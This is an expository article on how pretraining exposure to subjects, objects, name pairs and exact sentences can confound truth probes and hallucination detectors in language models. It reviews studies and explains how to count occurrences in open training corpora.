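# Estimating pretraining exposure and controlling for it in language model probing

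## How training frequency can pass for truth in a probe

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers create it mainly through pretraining, in which they feed it a very large collection of text, called the corpus, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer in turn, the model computes a vector of activations for every token, usually a few thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer.

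Hidden states come without labels, so researchers use probes to look for information in them. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and turns it into a probability. To make a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand short factual statements, such as "Lyon is a city in France" and "Lyon is a city in Peru", and stores the hidden state at the last token of each. The researcher then fits the probe to the labels "true" and "false" on some of the statements and tests it on the rest. Azaria and Mitchell trained such a classifier in 2023, and Marks and Tegmark later reported linear structure in hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts this work and warns that a probe may learn its task from the training labels, whatever the hidden states encode.

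The usual score for a probe is the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

A high AUC shows that the hidden states differ between the true and false statements in a dataset, but that difference need not be truth. Some people, places and facts appear in a training corpus millions of times and others once or never, and this pretraining exposure affects how familiar the model is with them. If the true statements in a dataset concern better-known things than the false ones, a probe that detects only familiarity will score well on truth. Exposure is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and the probe's score and so creates an association between them.

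Such an imbalance is easy to create by accident. Researchers often make false statements by swapping the object of a true one, such as replacing "France" with "Peru" in a sentence about Lyon. The subject stays the same, but "Lyon" appears with "France" far more often than with "Peru". Other studies label examples by whether the model answered correctly. Models answer more accurately about famous people, so famous people are overrepresented among the examples labeled correct.

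Suppose that 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones concern familiar pairs, and that a probe perfectly detects familiarity but can't detect truth. If we draw one true and one false statement at random, only the true one is familiar in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of draws, and only the false one is familiar in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The remaining 38% are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, which many readers would take as decent evidence of a truth signal.

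The example assumes that a simple classifier can read familiarity from hidden states, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that it can in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The dataset held 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). A linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 before the model began its answer. Simpler statistics of the activations separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the oddity of made-up names does not account for the result. Telling right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but results were inconsistent across models, and Brzezinka treats that figure as only suggestive because it rests on 42 athletes.

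### Frequency as an explanation

The idea of explaining a model's performance by counting its training data owes much to a study of arithmetic, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used three models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, and counted how often each number occurs in it and how often numbers occur together within a window of five tokens. They then gave the models problems such as "What is 24 times 18?" and computed a performance gap, defined as accuracy on the 10% of items with the most frequent terms minus accuracy on the 10% with the least frequent.

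GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, answered 25.5% of multiplication items correctly when given two worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy gap between frequent and rare items was 69 percentage points when items were ranked by the frequency of one operand, 84 points for both operands together, and 87 points for one operand together with the answer. On addition, accuracy was higher, at 80.6%, and the gaps were smaller, at 29 to 45 points. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, though a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either. Even the rare numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, so unfamiliar tokens are an unlikely cause of the gaps.

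Razeghi and colleagues also removed the number triples that the model had most likely memorised whole, those with accuracy above 85%, and accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency. They made no causal claim, and they cited earlier experiments by Kassner and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues that varied training frequency directly. They contributed a simple statistic and recommended that evaluators take the training data into account.

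In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tied factual recall to the popularity of the entity, and Kandpal and colleagues tied it to the number of supporting documents. Breaking results down by popularity is now close to routine. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, and reports that GPT-5.4's recall rises from 0.34 to 0.47 with popularity while Llama 4 Scout's hardly changes. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) checks its popularity score against text frequency and page views. These studies all concern what models answer. For a truth probe, the question is whether the same variable also explains what a classifier finds inside the model.

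### Two kinds of wrong answer

The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025; published in Findings of the ACL, 2026). Cheang and colleagues drew 12,293 queries from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. LLaMA got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

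Their main step was to divide the wrong answers by how the model had arrived at them. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens in its computation at a given token. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They used the average shift over the correct answers as a threshold. They call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift is above the threshold, which means it depends heavily on the name, and an unassociated hallucination if its shift is below the threshold, which means the name hardly matters.

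In the paper's example of an associated error, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, and that association can produce the right answer about where Obama studied but the wrong one about where he was born. In its example of an unassociated error, a model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". On LLaMA, 1,406 of the wrong answers were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

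They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each, over five random splits. Three detectors were probes on the model's internal signals. Of the other two, one used only the probability of the answer token, and the other used only the person's average monthly Wikipedia page views, a proxy for exposure. The AUCs on LLaMA were as follows.

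| Signal | Correct against associated | Correct against unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention weights to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (bottom row) contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they separate correct answers from unassociated errors at 0.87, within 0.06 of the best probe. They fail to separate correct answers from associated errors, and the probes' scores on that comparison fall to between 0.58 and 0.69. The score of the last-token probe on Mistral drops similarly, from 0.92 to 0.63.

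Most studies do not divide their wrong answers this way. In the natural mixture on LLaMA, 84% of the errors are unassociated. The AUC against a mixture is the weighted average of the AUCs against its parts, so page views alone would score about 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48 ≈ 0.81 on the whole dataset. A probe AUC of 0.81 on these queries would therefore not be evidence that the probe detects anything beyond what page views measure.

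The pattern arises because the mix of answers changes with a person's popularity. Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three bins by page views. In the lowest bin, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest bin, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Correct answers and associated errors are both more common for famous people, so a detector cannot use fame to tell them apart. Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors in the lowest bin and 29% in the highest, so a detector that relies on familiarity does worst on the subjects people ask about most.

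Further measurements inside LLaMA support this. The vectors for people's names have nearly the same average length in correct answers and associated errors, but are about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors form a separate cluster, while those of associated errors overlap almost completely with those of correct answers.

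Some of this similarity comes from the method, because Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as those that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge that this builds in a resemblance in attention, but point out that a different intervention, disrupting the hidden states directly, gives similar results. The study covers only four relations, and all its subjects are people. Its labels also record whether the model's own answer was right, which is related to but different from whether a statement written by someone else is true.

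### Reading prevalence before the answer

That study inferred familiarity from the pattern of successes and failures. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, looked for it directly in the hidden states. They asked models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers from eight disciplines, and used a paper's citation count as a proxy for its prevalence in training data. Errors fell steeply as citations rose. On an error scale from 0 for a perfect author list to 1 for a wholly wrong one, GPT-4o scored above 0.98 on papers with at most two citations and 0.36 on the most cited.

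They probed two models with accessible internals, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any name, compressed it to 100 dimensions and fitted a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the citation count. On papers outside the fitting sample, the regression explained 61.5% of the variance for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. On the simpler task of distinguishing the least cited quarter of papers from the most cited quarter, the AUC was 0.975 for Qwen and 0.970 for Mistral.

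The controls make it unlikely that the hidden state reflects only the topic or a title that sounds important. Field, year, number of authors and title length together explain 3.9% of the variance, and a regression on the words and meaning of the title explains 13%. After Zhong and colleagues removed everything that the title predicts, the hidden states still explained 52% for Qwen and 48% for Mistral. The result barely changed within single disciplines and disappeared when the citation counts were shuffled.

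Decoded prevalence also correlates with accuracy. For Qwen, the error score falls from 0.994 in the tenth of papers with the lowest decoded prevalence to 0.843 in the highest tenth. In a mediation analysis, the decoded value accounts for an estimated 67% of the link between citations and errors for Qwen and 52% for Mistral. These figures are correlational, so Zhong and colleagues also intervened. For each model, they took 50 papers that it normally attributes correctly and pushed the hidden states away from the prevalence direction. The error rate rose from 10% to 58% for Qwen and from 36% to 64% for Mistral. However, pushing in random directions caused much of the same increase, with error rates of up to 48% for Qwen and 52% for Mistral, and pushing the opposite way did not correct failed answers. The evidence that models use this signal is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it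 is present.

A classifier similar to a truth probe, applied to the hidden states of the generated names, separated real authors from fabricated ones with an AUC of about 0.81 in both models. That comparison pools papers of all citation levels, and real authors presumably come disproportionately from the highly cited ones, so some of this separation may well reflect prevalence in the training data.

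### How far the evidence reaches

Together, these studies show that hidden states carry a strong familiarity signal before the model answers, and that in at least one common kind of dataset this signal can account for most of a detector's apparent success. They do not show that every truth probe detects only exposure. The regression in *Dreaming Up Authors* was fitted to predict citations, so it leaves open what a probe trained on truth would detect. In Cheang and colleagues' results, the best probe still had an AUC of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) on associated errors, where page views were at chance. The remaining signal could be a weak truth signal or a finer form of exposure that page views miss, such as how often the person and the answer occur together.

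Truth and training frequency are hard to separate even in an artificial experiment. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, list corpus frequency among the things confounded with truth in natural text, and they built a toy world in which every subject occurs equally often. Each training sequence holds two subjects, each followed by an attribute, and the attributes are either both correct or both random. A model can therefore predict the second attribute better if it tracks whether the first was correct. Small models trained on these sequences first memorised the pairs and only later developed hidden states in which a linear classifier could separate true from false. Subject frequency cannot explain that separation, but the correct attribute in this world is by definition the one that most often follows the subject, so the experiment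 cannot distinguish truth from pair frequency.

Some probes have survived a check against a rival explanation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe for fabricated citations that had to beat a classifier based on question difficulty before its result could count. The difficulty score separated fabricated from real citations at 0.504, and a version of it predicted from the same hidden states reached 0.522, so the probe was not detecting difficulty. The check did not cover exposure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, so exposure is not the only possible confound. Whether a given probe tracks familiarity has to be tested case by case.

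The first step is to choose which exposure to hold fixed. In the Lyon example, the true and false statements share a subject, so matching on the subject's fame would change nothing, and the relevant exposure is that of the pair. The second step is to measure that exposure, by counting in the corpus if it is public and through a proxy if it is not. Any such measure is partly wrong, and its error has to be estimated before the measure is used, because an inaccurate proxy leaves some of the confounding in place while seeming to remove it. The third step is to adjust the probe's result, for instance by comparing true and false statements of similar exposure. The last is to test the adjusted result, ideally on a model or dataset in which someone has varied exposure on purpose.

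## Choosing which exposure to hold fixed: subject, object, pair or sentence

The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has several exposures. A large corpus contains many mentions of Paris and many of France, fewer documents that mention both, and fewer still that contain the sentence word for word. Swapping the object to make a false statement, as in the earlier example of Lyon and Peru, leaves the subject's exposure unchanged. Swapping the subject, as in "Lyon is the capital of France", leaves the object's exposure unchanged but lowers the exposure of both the subject and the pair. Either swap makes the exact sentence much rarer.

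Which of these counts should be equal for true and false statements depends on what the researchers want to claim. A model knows that Paris is the capital of France because the two appeared together many times in its corpus, so controlling for all of that exposure may remove the very knowledge the study is meant to detect.

### Confounder or mediator

Suppose a researcher builds a dataset of statements about capitals and makes the false ones by swapping the subject. The true statements concern Paris, Madrid and Tokyo, and the false ones concern Lyon, Seville and Osaka. In a causal diagram of this dataset, arrows run from the researcher's procedure to both the label and subject exposure, because the procedure determines which statements are true and puts capitals in the true statements and lesser-known cities in the false ones. Subject exposure then affects the probe's score through familiarity.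 No arrow runs from truth to subject exposure, because writing a false statement about Lyon does not change how often Lyon appears in the pretraining data. Subject exposure is therefore a confounder, and holding it fixed removes an association between the label and the probe's score that does not come from truth.

Pair exposure, by contrast, is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from truth to the probe's score. Because Paris is the capital of France, people write about the two together, and the model learns the fact from the many documents in the corpus that contain both names. Truth affects pair exposure, which affects the model's knowledge and, through it, the score. Adjusting for pair exposure therefore removes part of the effect under study.

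Pair exposure can also affect probe results in a second way. If two names often appear together in the pretraining data, the combination will be familiar to the model whether or not it has learned how they are related, and a probe may pick up that familiarity. Pair exposure therefore contributes to both the signal the researcher wants and the one they want to exclude, so adjusting for the pair count weakens both.

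Holding pair exposure fixed need not remove the wanted signal entirely, because documents also differ in what they assert about the names they contain. "Sydney" and "Australia" very probably occur together more often than "Canberra" and "Australia", yet the documents that name Australia's capital name Canberra. If a probe scores "Canberra is the capital of Australia" above the same statement about Sydney, pair exposure can't be the reason. Comparisons like this one test for knowledge that came from the content of the text, but they can't show such knowledge in the more usual case where the true pair is also the more common one.

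When the labels record whether the model's own answers were right, as in Cheang and colleagues' study, exposure comes before the label in the causal order. If a person's name and birthplace often appear together in the pretraining data, the model is more likely to give the right birthplace, and the combination is more likely to be familiar to it. Pair exposure then influences both the label and the probe's score, which makes it a confounder. Adjusting for it still discards some real differences in knowledge, but any remaining separation in the probe's scores comes from something other than the measured exposure.

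### What each adjustment estimates

Statisticians call a variable that an analysis holds fixed a covariate, and each choice of covariate gives a probe's AUC a different meaning.

Holding subject and object exposure fixed gives the AUC among statements about equally well-known things. This AUC still reflects all of the model's knowledge of the fact, along with its familiarity with the pair. Researchers can often get this control through the design of the dataset, without counting occurrences in the pretraining data. For example, if a dataset contains the true statements about Paris and France and about Madrid and Spain, plus the two false statements that swap the countries, every subject and every object appears in one true statement and one false one. Any score that depends only on the subject or only on the object then has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A high AUC on such a dataset shows that the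 probe responds to the combination, but it could be responding to the combination's truth or to its frequency.

Holding pair exposure fixed addresses that question, but doing so on its own brings in a new imbalance, which some arithmetic makes visible. Let a corpus hold N documents, with the subject in c_s of them, the object in c_o, and both in c_so. If the two names were scattered independently, they would meet in about c_s × c_o / N documents. The ratio of the actual number to this expected number is the lift, L = N × c_so / (c_s × c_o), so that

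c_so = L × c_s × c_o / N.

True pairs usually have a high lift, because writers mention related things together. If a true and a false pair have the same c_so, the false pair will therefore usually have a lower lift and more frequent names.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has a billion documents, of which 1 million mention Lyon, 20 million mention France and 2 million mention Peru. If mentions were independent, Lyon and Peru would appear together in 2,000 documents. Suppose they do, and that French towns appear with France 20 times as often as chance predicts. A French town that shares 2,000 documents with France then appears in only 5,000 documents. A true statement matched to "Lyon is a city in Peru" on pair exposure would therefore be about a town mentioned 1/200 as often as Lyon.

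In a dataset matched this way, the false statements concern the more famous places. A probe that responds to fame would therefore score false statements higher, which could push its AUC below 0.5 or cancel out a genuine truth signal. As the diagram shows, truth and fame both raise pair exposure, so holding it fixed creates a correlation between them. The remedy is to hold subject, object and pair exposure fixed together. This compares true and false pairs whose names are equally famous and equally associated, but few datasets contain many such pairs.

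Sentence exposure is the narrowest of the four. A model may assign a high probability to "Paris is the capital of France" because that exact sentence appeared thousands of times in its training data, and a probe could respond to the familiar wording. True sentences occur in the corpus much more often than their false variants, so a researcher will find few common false sentences to compare with common true ones. The researcher can instead test only statements, true or false, that never occur word for word in the corpus. The AUC then measures how well the probe works on wording that is new to the model, though pair exposure can still differ. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted names. They speculate that the way a fact is presented has little effect on learning, but they did not test this. If they are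 right, exact wording would be a minor concern for short factual statements.

### Counting documents that contain both names

There is good evidence that models learn a fact through exposure to the pair. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions and reduced each to two entities. For example, "In what city was the poet Dante born?" becomes Dante Alighieri and Florence. They then ran an entity linker, which maps names in a text to database entries, over several training corpora and counted the documents that mention both entities for each question.

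Accuracy rose steeply with this count. BLOOM-176B, which has a public corpus, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents contained the pair and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was also over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. The same count therefore corresponds to different amounts of learning in different models, so a cut-off that works for one may be wrong for another.

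Rare questions might be harder, which would produce the same curve without any effect of exposure. Kandpal and colleagues checked this on Natural Questions, using human raters who were given the relevant background text. The raters did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted documents and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that the link is causal.

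Their most useful result for choosing a unit is a comparison with two simpler counts, the number of documents that mention the question's entity and the number that mention the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but neither did when the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that the simpler counts predict accuracy only because common entities tend to appear with other entities more often. In the diagram's terms, an entity's fame helps the model learn a fact by raising the number of documents that contain the pair.

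That comparison covers only the bottom of the range, where models get few questions right and there is little variation for any count to predict. A comparison among pairs with, say, a thousand documents each would be more convincing. The pair count is also noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% held enough information to answer the question, another 27% held some relevant information, and about 40% held none. Where a question named several entities, they used the one that occurs most often with the answer, which makes their counts a little high. They also dropped questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, so their data contain nothing about facts whose two entities never appear in the same document.

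A pair count from one corpus seems to carry over to others. Counts for the same TriviaQA questions in the Pile, ROOTS, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia had rank correlations with one another of 0.87 to 0.97.

### Pair counts and linear structure

Kandpal and colleagues studied models' answers, but a probe is trained on hidden states, so it also matters whether the same count predicts how the model represents a fact. Merullo and colleagues examined this with linear relational embeddings, a method earlier researchers had adapted to language models.

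Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model computes its way to "trumpet" through many layers of nonlinear operations. A linear relational embedding replaces that computation, for one relation at a time, with a single matrix and a single vector. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o the hidden state at the last token in the final layer, from which the model predicts the next word. The method looks for a matrix W and a vector b such that

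o ≈ Ws + b

for every subject in the relation. To find them, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of the relation and computed for each the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much every number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, rescaled by a factor chosen for each relation, and b is the average of what the linear part leaves over.

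Two scores measure the quality of the result. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the linear formula yields the same next token as the model. Causality is the share of edits made with W that change the model's answer to the intended one. For example, a researcher might edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". Merullo and colleagues preferred causality because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same token for almost every subject, as it may early in training.

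They applied the method to 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital and a person's mother, in three models with public corpora, GPT-J and the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they could reconstruct the training data in its original order, so they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text that a model processes at once. They averaged these counts over each relation and repeated the analysis at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

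In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with the average pair count (r = 0.82) than with the subject count (0.66) or the object count (0.59). There also appears to be a threshold. Average causality exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues regard as nearly perfectly linear, once the average pair count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in training a relation reached the threshold, and relations with very frequent pairs already had good linear representations at the first checkpoint. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

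If thresholds like these also apply to truth probes, a tenfold difference in pair exposure matters a lot between 300 and 3,000 occurrences and perhaps very little between 300,000 and 3 million. A researcher with limited data would do best to balance true and false statements around the threshold. But the figures are averages over whole relations, so individual pairs may behave differently.

A model can also recall facts without representing the relation in a strongly linear way. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples in the prompt, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%, and each star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. A truth probe is usually linear as well, although it looks for one direction that separates true from false rather than a map from subjects to objects. It may therefore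 miss rare facts that the model can recall. A low AUC on rare facts would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't know them, and a dataset that mixes common and rare facts could show an exposure effect that comes from how the model stores facts rather than whether it knows them.

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because training models on altered data was too expensive. The pair count also works less well outside encyclopedic facts. For eight commonsense relations, its correlation with the causality score was 0.42. One of these relations links "researching history" to "historian", but a text can describe what historians do in many ways without using that phrase. The pair count is therefore a poor measure of exposure to facts that no two names reliably identify.

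### A second set of correlations

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports similar correlations for a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, over 28 relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues computed them as baselines for their own predictor.

| Average count for the relation | Merullo and colleagues: OLMo models, causality, Pearson | Rohweder and colleagues: OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness, Spearman |
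|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The two studies differ in ways that make their columns hard to compare, so the object's lead over the pair in the second column doesn't necessarily contradict the first. Rohweder and colleagues scored faithfulness, which Merullo and colleagues avoided because a repetitive model can inflate it. Rohweder and colleagues also used Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks, while Merullo and colleagues used Pearson's, which compares values. Rohweder and colleagues counted documents that contained both exact names anywhere, ignoring aliases, while Merullo and colleagues required the names to share a training sequence. Finally, Rohweder and colleagues studied a finished model, while Merullo and colleagues followed each relation through training, during which its count can only rise.

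The two studies also use different relations, which may explain the strong result for object frequency. Rohweder and colleagues included the relation between a landmark and its continent, which Merullo and colleagues had dropped because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. In the newer study, this relation has 189 subjects for each distinct object and a faithfulness of 0.92, while the relation between a person and their father has one subject per object and a faithfulness of 0.07. When only a few answers are possible, a linear formula can agree with the model without extracting much information from the subject. Continents are also far more common in text than the names of people's fathers, so object frequency may partly reflect how few answers are possible. The faithfulness score is also based only on the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people in the relation that asks for their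 university, the model's answer begins with the token "University".

Sampling error is also large. A standard approximation for 28 relations gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for the pair and 0.25 to 0.8 for the object, and these overlap too much to rank the two. The interval for the subject, roughly −0.3 to 0.5, includes zero. Rohweder and colleagues call these associations exploratory and did not adjust their p-values for the number of measures they tried.

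They also computed conditional frequencies, such as the share of the subject's documents that mention the object, c_so / c_s. This share had a correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness, while the reverse share, c_so / c_o, had a correlation of −0.41. As Rohweder and colleagues point out, the first share divided by the second equals c_o / c_s, so conditional frequencies partly reflect how common each name is on its own. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a tight association makes a fact harder to decode. Adjusting for a conditional frequency means adjusting for a mixture of pair and entity exposure, so it may be better to enter the counts separately.

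In both studies, the subject count predicts linear structure less well than the pair count does, which agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' result for question answering. How well the object count predicts it is less settled. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same score and the same relations, a study that claims to control for more than fame should hold the object's exposure fixed as well as the pair's.

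### One entity under several names

Each of these counts requires deciding what to count as a mention. The footballer Pelé also appears in text as Edson Arantes do Nascimento, so a statement that uses his full name refers to a famous person by a rare string. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) studied which frequency matters in such cases, the entity's under all its names or that of the name used in the question.

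RedirectQA is a dataset of questions about 14,672 facts. For each fact, one question uses the title of the subject's Wikipedia article (the canonical name), and others use names that redirect to that article, such as birth names, abbreviations and common misspellings. Changing only the name often changed whether a model answered correctly. For example, Pythia-12B said that David Guetta was a DJ, but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. All 13 models in the study showed such reversals. They were less common for small spelling differences than for aliases and abbreviations.

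For the models with public corpora, Nishida and colleagues used an entity linker to count how often each subject was mentioned under any name (entity frequency) and under the exact name in the question (name frequency). The two counts are correlated, so they computed partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing what a third variable predicts of each. In Pythia-12B, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.142 with entity frequency, holding name frequency fixed, and of 0.074 with name frequency, holding entity frequency fixed. On questions with canonical names, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009, so the frequency of the usual name added almost nothing once entity frequency was accounted for.

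The stronger predictor varies across models. Over all questions in OLMo 2 32B, name frequency correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than entity frequency did (0.083 against 0.064), though entity frequency was still the stronger predictor on canonical names. All of these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variance in accuracy. The Pythia analysis also kept only 4,284 of the 30,560 questions, not counting paraphrases, because the linker had to find both the entity and the exact name in the corpus and often could not do so for rare names. Nishida and colleagues did not count pairs, so the effect of entity frequency here may well be the effect of pair exposure that Kandpal and colleagues found.

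For a truth probe, this supports counting each entity under all its aliases and writing the statements with canonical names. If a dataset mixes canonical names with nicknames or abbreviations, the frequency of the specific name used is a second covariate. It becomes a confounder if the true and false statements differ in how they name entities.

A null result from another benchmark shows what can happen when the unit is too coarse. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction to each of 100 Wikipedia articles, then made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. Models can answer from the text provided in either case, yet most did worse on the invented versions. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.6%.

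If exposure to the real names explains this drop, the drop should be larger for articles with more frequent names. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each replaced name appears in the model's training data, averaged the counts within each article, and compared the logarithm of that average with the article's drop in accuracy. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. They state that this result does not rule out an influence of exposure.

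Several features of the measure would hide an effect of exposure. The average covers every replaced name in the article, while a question may involve only one or two of them. All the articles are about famous topics, so the range of exposure is narrow. An ordinary mean depends mostly on its largest values. If nine names occur 1,000 times each and a tenth occurs 10 million times, the mean is about 1 million. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a typical count of about 2,500. The choice does not always matter this much. For pair counts averaged over a relation, Rohweder and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.42 when they took logarithms before averaging and 0.46 when they took them afterward.

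### Matching the unit to the claim

The exposure to hold fixed follows from what a study says its probe detects.

| Claim about the probe | Exposure to hold fixed | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| It detects truth and not the fame of the things mentioned | Subject and object | How often the two occur together |
| It detects truth and not the association between two names | Pair, together with subject and object | What the documents say about the two |
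| It detects truth and not familiar wording | The exact sentence, preferably with a count of zero throughout | How often the two occur together |
| It separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones | Subject, the answer the model gave, and the pair they form | Knowledge that these counts do not predict |

The first claim is the weakest, and careful dataset design can often secure it without any counting. Most readers will take a "truth probe" to make the second claim, which is the hardest to establish because the model learned the fact mainly from seeing the subject and object together. In the last case, the relevant object is the answer the model produced. If the model wrongly gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the study needs the count for Obama and Chicago.

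To claim both that a model has learned certain facts and that a probe detects their truth, researchers should report the probe's AUC under two controls. The first holds subject and object exposure fixed but lets pair exposure vary, so the AUC still includes whatever familiarity with the pair contributes. The second also holds pair exposure fixed, which removes some of the knowledge the model gained from seeing the pair. If the AUC is 0.90 under the first control and 0.85 under the second, pair exposure explains little and the choice of control hardly matters. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the probe may be detecting association, or it may be detecting knowledge that the model gained through frequent exposure. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than counts, such as false statements with common pairs, like the one about Sydney, or a model trained on deliberately altered data.

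## Counting occurrences in an open training corpus

When a model's corpus is public, a researcher can count the names in a few thousand statements in minutes. Making sure the counts are meaningful takes longer, because changing only the capitalization of a name can shrink its count more than thirtyfold. The researcher needs to find the text the model was trained on, list each entity's names, turn them into queries, run the counts, test any counts of zero, and take logarithms, in this order.

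### Finding the text the model saw

Developers usually pretrain a model on a large mixture of web text, then finish on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture in a stage called mid-training or annealing. A public index, a searchable copy of a corpus, may cover only the first mixture. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted sentences in an index of OLMo-mix-1124, the main pretraining corpus of the OLMo 2 models. All three OLMo 2 models in that study were also annealed on text outside the index, so the counts exclude any exposure during that stage. Because annealing mixtures often favor reference works, the counts may miss more exposure to facts about cities and people than the amount of missing text suggests. Developers may also train on some sources several times, which a count over the corpus files doesn't capture because it includes each source only once.

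Kandpal and colleagues found that pair counts carry over well between corpora, so a similar corpus can replace the model's own when counting pairs. Counts of exact sentences carry over much less well. Nik Khah compared OLMo-mix-1124 with the Pile on 747 sentences from the middles of six novels, and the two sets of counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Most of these sentences occur tens of times in a corpus, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation, but the ratio of the two counts was also about 27 times higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. A study that controls for sentence exposure therefore needs the model's own corpus.

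### How the search tools count

Reading the whole corpus once for each of thousands of names would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. The left column below is the suffix array for the corpus "to be or not to be", with its words numbered from 0 to 5.

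| Position | Text that begins there |
|---|---|
| 5 | be |
| 1 | be or not to be |
| 3 | not to be |
| 2 | or not to be |
| 4 | to be |
| 0 | to be or not to be |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "To be" begins the last two rows, so its count is 2. The program finds the first and last rows of this block by binary search. It looks at the middle row, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, and discards the other half. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, about 40 halvings find each end of the block. The count is exact, however long or common the phrase is.

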